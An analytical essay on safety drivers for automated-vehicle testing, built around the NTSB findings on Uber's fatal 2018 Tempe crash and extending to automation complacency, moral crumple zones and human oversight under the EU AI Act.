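Training seems to help most with failures that people can learn to anticipate. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 participants to identify such failures. When one was coming, they changed how they watched the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable failures. A safety driver who knows that the latest release handles a certain junction badly should benefit in the same way.

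General instruction was less effective in Victor's study. Sixteen of the 60 people who had taken the class (27%) hit the obstacle, compared with five of the 16 who had only read a short manual (31%). Chance could easily explain that difference. The class took half an hour, usually some days before the drive, and then another half hour in the car gave people reasons to trust it. Professional training is longer and includes practice on a track, so it may work better. It can also teach drivers how to brake and steer in an emergency, which matters because Koopman and Osyk require the driver to both notice a failure and manage it well.

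Another approach is to plant faults so that failures stop being rare. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with rare ones, even when signals became rare for both groups. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a gentler version, handing control back to the operator from time to time, as an established way to prevent complacency. Planted faults would also give drivers feedback on whether they were paying enough attention, which they seldom get on an ordinary shift.

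One recent failure may not be enough, though. In Victor's second experiment, the SUV drifted into the next lane about 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag. Drivers might also learn to recognize the planted faults and still miss other kinds. And a company can't make a car swerve toward a cyclist to test its driver. On public roads it would have to use something harmless, such as an unexpected handover on an empty street, and save the dangerous faults for a track.

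SAE International includes some of these measures in J3018, its voluntary guidance on training safety drivers and testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads. Following this recognized procedure is better than having each test team invent its own. But a company that follows it could still have drivers who miss, for example, 5% of hazardous failures, and would need to measure how often they miss them to find out.

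### The case for safety drivers

Templeton accepts that testing with safety drivers puts the public at risk, and compares it to teaching teenagers to drive. A teenager starts in a parking lot but soon must practice on real roads, with an instructor who may have a second brake pedal. Society allows this even though the lessons mainly improve one driver, whereas engineers can correct a test car's mistake in every car in the fleet. Templeton concedes that a developer with billions of dollars can afford precautions that a driving school can't, and that a safety driver's job is harder than an instructor's because it goes on for so long.

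The comparison between a safety driver and a driving instructor works best for early software. A teenager makes mistakes constantly, which keeps the instructor alert, and after a few months the instructor gets out of the car. A safety driver may spend years supervising a car that keeps improving. Templeton also mentions airline pilots, who supervise an autopilot for most of a flight, but notes that they have plenty of time to respond except at landing.

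His standard for acceptable risk is that the car and crew together should be no more dangerous than an ordinary driver. Delivering a pizza also puts people at risk, for a much smaller benefit. He suggests that the driver's mistakes should be roughly independent of the car's. They might even tend to happen at different times, since a complicated junction is hard for the software but also makes the driver pay attention. That may be true of busy streets, but the errors that worry Victor and his colleagues happen on easy roads, where the car has driven well and the driver expects it to continue.

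Early test records suggest that professional drivers did much better than Victor's volunteers. In Google's first filing with California, simulations showed that 13 takeovers by its drivers had prevented a collision, and Google attributed none of its cars' collisions in that period to the software. If the drivers had missed 28% of such failures, as in the laboratory, their chance of catching 13 in a row would have been about 1.4%. The 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 21%, which rules out the laboratory rate, but the true rate could still have been alarming.

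Those drivers were also reminded often that the car could fail. They had a reportable disengagement about every 1,200 miles, counting both system failures and their own interventions. Their record is therefore mostly evidence about Koopman and Osyk's second region, where everyone agrees that supervision can work, and less about a car that goes 20,000 miles between disengagements.

Even at that stage, a trained driver could make the same mistake as Victor's volunteers. In February 2016, a Google test car moved into the path of a bus in Mountain View, California, and the two collided at low speed. According to Google's accident report to the state, the safety driver had seen the bus in the mirror but expected it to slow down or stop, and so did not intervene. The software had made the same prediction, so the driver's error and the car's were not independent.

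Later crash records could show whether supervised fleets meet Templeton's standard for ordinary accidents, but not for deaths. By his rough figures, an ordinary driver has an injury accident every 2 million miles and a fatal one every 80 million. Over the 3.9 million supervised miles that California counted in the year to November 2024, such a driver would have, on average, about eight police-reported accidents, two injury accidents and 0.05 fatal ones. A fleet whose drivers had become dangerously inattentive might have noticeably more police-reported and injury accidents than that. But even if its fatal crash rate were five times an ordinary driver's, it would still have a 78% chance of having no fatal crash that year.

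Templeton wants companies to test safety drivers on the road or in simulators to find out whether they miss one dangerous incident in 100, in 1,000 or in 100,000. California's disengagement rule never required companies to report that rate.

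## The Tempe crash and the protections that a human backup replaced

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo test SUV from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed her. The SUV's automated driving system had been driving for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car and had been looking down. It was the first death in a crash involving an autonomous test vehicle.

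The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transportation accidents but does not assign legal blame. Its investigators had the car's sensor data and camera video. They found that Uber had switched off or dropped several protections, which left the safety driver as almost the only one remaining.

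### The last six seconds

The SUV was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had driven it 73 times. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right at a point without a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | ADS's label for Herzberg | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
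| 6 | 44 | None yet | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | ADS predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Same prediction |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | ADS predicts that she will move along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Prediction alternates too |
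| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | ADS predicts that she will stay still, then that she will ride along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Herzberg is partly in the SUV's lane, and the ADS plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | ADS recognizes an emergency but holds off braking |
| About 1 | 43 | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | ADS sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
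| 0.02 | 39 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the ADS |
| 0 | 39 | | Impact |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the ADS failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's previous positions and on where objects of that type usually go. Whenever the software changed Herzberg's label, it treated her as a new object and discarded her previous positions, which would have shown that she was moving steadily toward the SUV's lane. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Until the last moments, both assumptions led it to predict that she would stay out of the SUV's path.

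The ADS finally generated a plan to steer past her on her right, the side she was walking toward, but 0.3 seconds later that plan was no longer possible.

Uber had not programmed the ADS to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber prepared its safety drivers for jaywalkers by using motorized dummies on a closed course, and drivers told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely. The company therefore knew about the hazard but relied largely on the safety driver to handle it.

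An inward-facing camera recorded where Vasquez was looking. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the SUV was moving on public roads looking toward the bottom of the center console. On the first lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. A sudden failure at a random moment in the drive would have had about a one-in-three chance of happening while she was looking down.

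About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control 3 seconds later. The only alert about Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet away and Herzberg was entering the left lane. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and respond, depending on whether the driver spotted her before the end of the curve.

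That estimate seems cautious. Investigators apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds the SUV needed to stop from the time before impact. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. By that calculation, a driver who saw Herzberg at the end of the curve could have waited about 2.6 seconds before braking at full force, compared with the agency's estimate of 1.9.

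Investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much farther than the dashboard video suggests. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look harder to avoid. In a police test, an officer driving the same SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, although the officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for.

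Even a driver who was watching the road might have waited too long for the car to act, as some did in the Swedish test-track experiment. The agency's "likely" is reasonable, but not every attentive driver would necessarily have saved Herzberg.

### A second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the SUV could manage on that road, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. It then began what Uber called "action suppression," in which it did not brake for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The pause was also meant to give the safety driver time to take over, but the software did not sound an alert when the pause began.

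Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms. A prototype sometimes detects hazards that aren't there, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the ADS was driving, though the NTSB report doesn't link any of those crashes to needless braking. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective."

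After the one-second delay, the ADS braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. It did not brake hard just to reduce the speed of an impact.

Under these rules, the ADS in practice had no emergency braking for a person who remained in its path. The rules defined an emergency as a situation in which braking within the limits could not prevent a collision. After another second at nearly full speed, the car would need to brake even harder, unless the hazard had moved or turned out to be false.

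Federal investigators initially explained that the car's automatic braking was off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior," and that the operator was expected to "intervene and take action" (Fortune, 2019). In its final report, the NTSB found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much braking could have helped. When the ADS recognized the emergency, the SUV was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Police tests found that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the SUV probably would still have hit her, but at a very low speed.

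Without the one-second delay, braking would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 miles per hour to the low or mid-30s, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the permitted rate of 5 meters per second cubed, the ADS needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its 0.71 g limit, but the SUV hit Herzberg after 1.2 seconds. Uber later raised the permitted rate to 20 meters per second cubed. With that rate and no delay, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive a collision at that speed, and a slower car would also have given Herzberg slightly more time to get out of its path.

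### The Volvo's own emergency braking

Volvo had built the SUV with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's automated driving system was in control.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other. The SUV's brake controller also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one to brake. The NTSB accepted that Uber was responding to real complications, but found that the company had removed a layer of protection "without replacing their full capabilities."

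Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction to find out how the factory system would have performed. The SUV avoided her in 17, mostly because braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, while Vasquez was still looking down, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. If Vasquez had reacted to the warning, she would have had a little over a second to brake.

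Volvo had a stake in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The original system would therefore probably have saved Herzberg's life, although nobody can be sure it would have detected her that night.

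### One person instead of two

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber had two people in each test car, and the one in the passenger seat logged events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs, so the safety driver also logged events, using a tablet mounted on the dashboard.

Uber said it used one-person crews because the tablet had made logging simple enough for one person and because smaller crews let it operate more cars. The NTSB agreed that the tablet simplified the work but noted that a driver working alone still had more to do than before. After a takeover, for example, two icons appeared on the tablet for 10 seconds, and Uber told drivers to press one if possible to record whether the situation had been hazardous. Drivers now had to look away from the road to do a task that someone else used to do.

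A second person could also have spotted Herzberg or reminded Vasquez to watch the road. They would probably help more with long distractions than with brief lapses, since few people would look down for 26.5 seconds with a colleague in the next seat.

### Footage that supervisors rarely reviewed

The inward-facing camera might have revealed the problem weeks earlier. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and its disciplinary policy listed dismissal as the penalty. Uber told investigators that managers checked the footage at random, but it had no record of how often. It also acknowledged that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a rule violation.

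Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 safety drivers using their phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Managers mostly reviewed footage after a complaint, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common phone use was. But Uber knew before the crash that some of its drivers were breaking the rule.

Uber also encouraged drivers to report one another, which can't have worked as well once they were alone in the car. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of her driving before the crash. She had received an award for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

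The NTSB found that Uber could monitor its drivers but rarely did, and that removing the second operator had made this lack of monitoring worse. The agency believed Uber had not adequately recognized the risk of automation complacency.

### A reassuring record

Uber's earlier crashes gave little warning of the one in Tempe. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while the ADS was driving. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of these, and in two more a pedestrian vandalized it. The Uber car hit something in only the remaining two. In one, it struck a bent post in a bicycle lane. In the other, the safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

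One of the earlier collisions had also happened in Tempe. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), an Uber SUV flipped onto its side there in March 2017, but nobody was seriously hurt and police cited the other driver.

Experience on the test route was no more informative about rare failures. Fifty thousand trips around an 11.2-mile loop come to about 560,000 miles. Covering that distance without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that fatal crashes happened less often than once every 190,000 miles. Even that figure would apply to cars with safety drivers, many working in pairs, and to several software versions.

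Uber also had no one whose main job was to consider the combined effect of its decisions. Its self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety in addition to running the tests, and had no background in safety management.

Each decision was easier to defend alone than combined with the others. Suppressing the brakes for a second was less risky with a watchful driver, and relying on a single driver was less risky if somebody checked the footage. The NTSB said that the effect of removing one layer of protection depends on the layers that remain. On March 18, the only remaining layer was one person on a night shift, supervising a car on a familiar route.

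### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. On March 26, Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. The company started again in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and reversed most of the decisions that investigators had questioned:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
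| Delay before emergency braking | 1 second | None |
| Hard braking to soften a collision | No | Yes |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off when the ADS is driving | On |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Inward-facing camera | Occasional review afterwards | Chime if the driver looks away for several seconds, with a report to the supervisor |
| Maximum time at the wheel | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |

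Uber solved the radar conflict within nine months by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority. Uber said it had seen no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay before emergency braking. But it was testing at 25 miles per hour or less, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45.

Uber's software from September 2018 kept an object's previous positions when its label changed, and it accounted for the possibility of jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, this version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Engineers had spent six months correcting the causes of this crash, so the result is weak evidence about how the software would handle an unfamiliar hazard.

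### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB named as the probable cause "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the ADS. It attributed that failure to her own phone, which had left her "visually distracted throughout the trip." It also listed three contributing factors at Uber:

- the company's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- its "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
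- its "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

The agency attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture." It also cited two further factors, "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk" and the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing." Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which the agency thought might have affected her perception and judgment.

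Arizona relied on the safety driver even more than Uber did. Seventeen days before the crash, the governor ordered companies testing empty cars to state in writing that their vehicles could stop safely after a failure. Companies that kept a person in the car didn't have to submit anything or meet any safety conditions beyond ordinary traffic law. Uber always had someone in the car, so it never filed a statement.

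Federal rules left a similar gap. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt (2019), told the Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that federal regulators traditionally oversee vehicles and states oversee drivers, a division that may not work for a test car when it isn't obvious whether the car or the driver is in control.

The agency recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, require every company that tests an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. It also recommended that NHTSA evaluate whether the safeguards in each assessment were adequate, including how the company monitored its safety drivers. The assessments were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one by late 2019, although 62 held permits to test in California alone.

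NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to promote transparency and safety. It had a point about evaluation, since nobody had a standard test of how well an ADS perceives its surroundings, but regulators don't need one to ask whether a company has switched off a car's emergency braking or whether anyone reviews the footage of its drivers.

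NHTSA asked the NTSB to classify its reply as acceptable. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a web page updated in April 2026, instead lists both recommendations as "Open – Unacceptable Response." According to the page, there are still no federal requirements for managing the safety risks of testing an ADS on public roads.

The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application from every company that wants to test, including a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive safety drivers. It also asked the state to have a group of experts review each application before issuing a permit. Both recommendations were still marked "Open – Await Response" in April 2026, more than six years after the agency made them.

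Two other recommendations are now closed, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. One, closed in December 2020, asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge all states to adopt a similar application process. The other asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. It closed in April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving division.

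Pennsylvania published guidance for companies in July 2018 without having received a recommendation, and officials told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced the guidance. For a permit to test above 25 miles per hour, a company needs either a second person in the front of the car or a safety driver with enhanced training. The permit is voluntary, but by late 2019 all six companies testing in the state had one and used two people.

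At the hearing on the crash, Sumwalt asked the rest of the industry, "Uber is now working on a safety management system. Are you?" (TTNews, *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing*).

### The legal outcome

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have handled the criminal case, but it had previously worked with Uber, so the case went first to prosecutors in neighboring Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation," but didn't explain how she had reached that conclusion. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, since the video probably did not show the scene accurately.

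Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided between the competing accounts of what she was looking at.

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her personal phone. Her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the camera had filmed her placing a phone at the bottom of the center console, where she later kept looking. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. NHPR reported that her lawyers later said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records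 establish that the show was playing but not that she was watching it, though by either account she was not watching the road.

On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offense was an "undesignated" felony, and ABC15's *Back-up driver in deadly Uber crash pleads guilty to reduced charge* reports that it would become a misdemeanor only if she completed her sentence.

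## How a human backup creates unwarranted confidence

Uber's software held off emergency braking for a second partly to give the safety driver time to act, and Arizona asked for no safety statement from companies that kept a person in the car. In both cases, the presence of a human led somebody to demand less of the rest of the system. Critics of human backups make a general argument out of this:

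1. A person is on hand to take over if the automation fails.
2. People therefore judge the operation to be safer.
3. The person catches fewer failures than they assume.
4. They therefore accept more risk than they would if they knew how often the person fails.

A safety driver is supposed to make it acceptable to test software that can't yet drive alone. The larger the share of hazardous failures the driver misses, the better the software has to be. If a company assumes its drivers miss 1% of these failures and they actually miss 28%, as the volunteers on the Swedish test track did, its cars will crash 28 times as often as it expected, however good or bad the software is.

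The size of the error therefore depends on both how good the backup is and what people believe about it. Psychologists have studied how well people supervise automation, but hardly anyone has studied what engineers, companies, regulators and the public believe about the backup.

### Who is overconfident?

The best evidence concerns Uber's engineers, who were counting on the driver when they added the one-second delay. Uber's decisions to switch off Volvo's emergency braking and drop the second operator fit the argument less well, since the company gave technical or practical reasons for them. Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, also notes in *Death By Uber 4*, his analysis of the Tempe crash, that an Uber engineer raised concerns a few days beforehand. If Uber ignored them, that is a different problem from sincerely overrating its drivers.

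*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how US aviation standards treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected as designed. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude and misread what was happening, and 228 people died. No certification covered how well the autopilot and the crew worked together.

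Engineers don't always make this mistake. Elish also reports that Google's self-driving project gave up on cars that would hand the hardest situations back to a person, because it decided it couldn't reasonably solve the handoff problem.

The evidence that companies treat a clean supervised record as proof of competence is mostly indirect. *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles* (LaCelle, 2021), a paper from the research nonprofit MITRE, describes the reasoning that a vehicle must be safe to deploy if it has driven thousands or millions of miles with few failures, but it doesn't name a company that reasoned this way. Companies do advertise their supervised records, as Cruise did in 2021, but an advertisement doesn't show what the engineers believe.

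*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), submitted to a US House subcommittee, states that companies have a huge incentive to cut corners and bet on getting lucky. A company that makes such a bet understands the risk, so false confidence doesn't explain why it cuts corners. Uber does seem to have misjudged Vasquez, though, since it gave her a performance award.

Regulators' leniency is documented, but usually without the reason for it. Koopman testified that in a growing number of states, a company needs little more than paperwork and proof of insurance to begin testing. If it then tests for about a year without a major crash, he said, it can probably get permission to remove the safety driver. This was his own assessment, and he didn't list cases.

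If he is right, the test is very weak. Suppose a company's ten cars each drive 25,000 miles in that year, and a "major crash" is one that injures somebody. Suppose also that the software on its own would injure somebody every 40,000 miles, but the safety drivers catch 90% of its hazardous failures. The fleet would then have a 54% chance of getting through the year without an injury, and the company could remove the drivers from cars that are 50 times as dangerous as Templeton's ordinary driver, who has an injury accident every 2 million miles.

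Regulators can reasonably ask less of supervised cars, since a driver does reduce the risk. Arizona's mistake was to ask nothing about the driver either. It could have required companies to explain how they would keep drivers attentive, as the NTSB later recommended.

Surveys show that a human backup reassures the public:

- Dong, DiScenna and Guerra (2019), in *Transit user perceptions of driverless buses*, surveyed 891 members of a university transit-pass program. Two-thirds were willing to ride a driverless bus with an employee on board, but only 13% without one.
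- In a survey of US adults reported by METRO Magazine, 69% said they would feel safer in a self-driving car with a human backup driver. Only 47% said the same about knowing that the car had passed rigorous testing and inspections.
- The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey* reports that 87% favored requiring a person behind the wheel of every driverless vehicle, ready to take control in an emergency.

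The bus result is the most striking, but the employee would also have provided customer service, so some respondents may have wanted help or company more than an emergency driver. In the METRO Magazine survey, 72% said they would feel safer if they could take over themselves, slightly more than said the same about having a backup driver. Yet most respondents would presumably have had no training.

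Two studies of real rides are harder to interpret because neither shows how much of the riders' trust was due to the person on board. Mcity, a research center at the University of Michigan, ran a "driverless" shuttle with safety conductors on board. It found that 86% of riders trusted the shuttle, compared with 66% of people who hadn't ridden it (Mcity, 2020), but people who already trusted it were probably more likely to ride. *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* (2022) found that older adults trusted automated vehicles more after a 90-minute ride with an operator present.

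These results don't show that the public is too confident, since people are right to feel safer if the backup helps. A better survey would ask people to estimate how many of a car's dangerous mistakes the safety driver would correct in time, out of every 100. Researchers could then compare the answers with a measured rate. People may not be very confident to begin with. In a later Pew Research Center survey, only 21% said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing the road with driverless vehicles.

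### The moral crumple zone

A fatal crash should make people less confident in a human backup, but they can go on believing the arrangement was sound if they blame the whole failure on one bad driver. Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone." Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure may take the blame for it despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

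Her first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room measured the water level directly, and the other indicators misled the operators into concluding that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission criticized the plant's management and recommended better control-room design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures."

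The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press called it a computer mistake. The technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has worked out the causes.

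The Tempe crash fits that pattern. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible. Federal investigators published their first account of the software's failures two months later.

Elish picked her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators take the blame for a machine's faults. She also writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability. The crash raised doubts about Uber's technology too. The company stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and the NTSB criticized it at length. But Vasquez was the only person who faced criminal charges.

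### Was the driver the probable cause?

Marc Green thinks the NTSB's report contradicts itself. The agency accepts that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation and that Uber gave Vasquez that job. Yet it names her inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's decisions only as contributing factors.

Marc Green suspects that the NTSB uses "probable cause" to mean whatever happened last before the crash, a convention he traces to Jerome Lederer, a pioneer of air safety. But in those final seconds, Herzberg was also crossing the road and the software was failing to predict her path. The agency called her crossing a contributing factor and left the software's failure out of its statement of causes. Green also cites a 2009 review of 27 NTSB investigations, in which the agency had named a human as the cause in 26.

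Developers often promote automation with a statistic based on the same convention, that human error causes 94% of crashes. According to Marc Green, the figure counts crashes in which the driver had the last chance to prevent the collision. NHTSA, which published it, warns against reading it as the share of crashes that drivers caused. Koopman told Congress that the industry's use of the figure is misleading.

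Marc Green is right that the agency applied its categories inconsistently, but he goes too far in concluding that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome. He argues that very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been watching the road. On the Swedish test track, drivers supervising a car at about the same speed had roughly three seconds to react to an obstacle, and 72% of them avoided it. Herzberg was harder to see, in dark clothes at night, but the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

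He also calls "automation complacency" a circular explanation, because investigators infer it from the crash it is supposed to explain. But the camera had filmed Vasquez looking down for about a third of the drive, which would have been evidence of inattention even if there had been no crash. He also accuses the NTSB of judging Vasquez with hindsight, yet he says Herzberg could easily have avoided the collision by waiting for a gap in traffic.

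To find the major causes, he asks who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the crash. By that standard, Uber was a much larger cause than Vasquez. It had months to plan its tests, and he adds that it chose an SUV, which is more likely than a sedan to kill a pedestrian it hits. His question seems the better one for preventing the next crash, but the answer doesn't settle whether Vasquez did anything wrong.

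There is a strong case that Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, was to blame. Uber was paying her to watch the road and had banned phones at the wheel. Vigilance research describes people who try to pay attention and fail, which could excuse a driver who stares ahead and misses a pedestrian. But Vasquez's account had been streaming a television show since the start of the trip, before her attention had time to fade. If she was watching it, she had decided not to do her job, and a long run of uneventful laps explains that decision but does not excuse it.

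She also had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who lacked an instrument they needed. She had a working brake pedal and a clear windshield. She fits Elish's definition only if one treats her attention as something she couldn't control.

Her lawyers say she was reading work messages while the show played on another phone. If that is true, Uber would bear more of the blame. It would also bear more if other drivers behaved the same way. Uber's infrequent checks caught 18 of them using phones, which suggests that the job encouraged it, but nobody knows how many drivers never did.

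Vasquez and Uber were probably both responsible. Blaming her doesn't mean excusing the company, and the NTSB did not excuse it. But punishing her could do little to protect the next pedestrian if another driver took over the same job under the same conditions. Koopman recommends making the manufacturer legally responsible when its "computer driver" breaches the duty of care a human driver would owe, partly to avoid a moral crumple zone.

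### Human oversight outside cars

Governments often require an official to oversee decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Ben Green examined 41 of these policies in 2022 and found that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight required of them. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimize faulty and controversial algorithms and give agencies a false sense of security about adopting them.

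His claim that oversight works badly rests on research into how people use algorithms. His claim that it legitimizes bad systems is harder to establish because it requires showing that an agency would have rejected or fixed an algorithm if no human had been reviewing it, and the text of a policy can't show that. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who says too many people see human oversight as a panacea, but this is an impression.

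The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The act also warns about a weakness of human oversight, automation bias, which it defines as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The system must come with whatever its overseers need "to remain aware" of this bias. An online edition of *Article 14* lists its effective dates as December 2, 2027, for uses such as education and asylum, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

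Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names no other. They find several weaknesses in it:

- It requires providers to make awareness possible but doesn't require anyone to reduce the bias itself.
- The duty falls on the company that supplies the system. The organization that uses it must assign competent people, but it has no matching duty concerning automation bias, even though it controls many of the working conditions that contribute to the problem.
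- It will be hard to enforce, because in many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have concluded.

They suggest that the technical standards now being written for the act should refer to the latest research on automation bias.

Awareness alone may not achieve much. On the Swedish track, teaching drivers about the car's limitations made little difference to how many hit the obstacle. The European Parliament seems to have understood this during the drafting, when it warned that a human in the loop isn't always a feasible way to correct problems and called for safety by design and proper training. The act's explanatory recitals no longer contain that warning.

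Human supervision should be easier to evaluate in self-driving cars than in most government decisions. When a car drifts toward a cyclist, everyone can agree on what the safety driver should have done, and the result is clear within seconds. An official who approves an algorithm's recommendation may never learn whether it was wrong.

### The case for keeping an imperfect backup

A mediocre safety driver still prevents crashes. If the software, routes and other safeguards stay the same, a driver who misses 28% of hazardous failures prevents 72% of the crashes that would happen without a driver, though a clumsy takeover may cause others. Removing the driver because people trust them too much would eliminate this partial protection.

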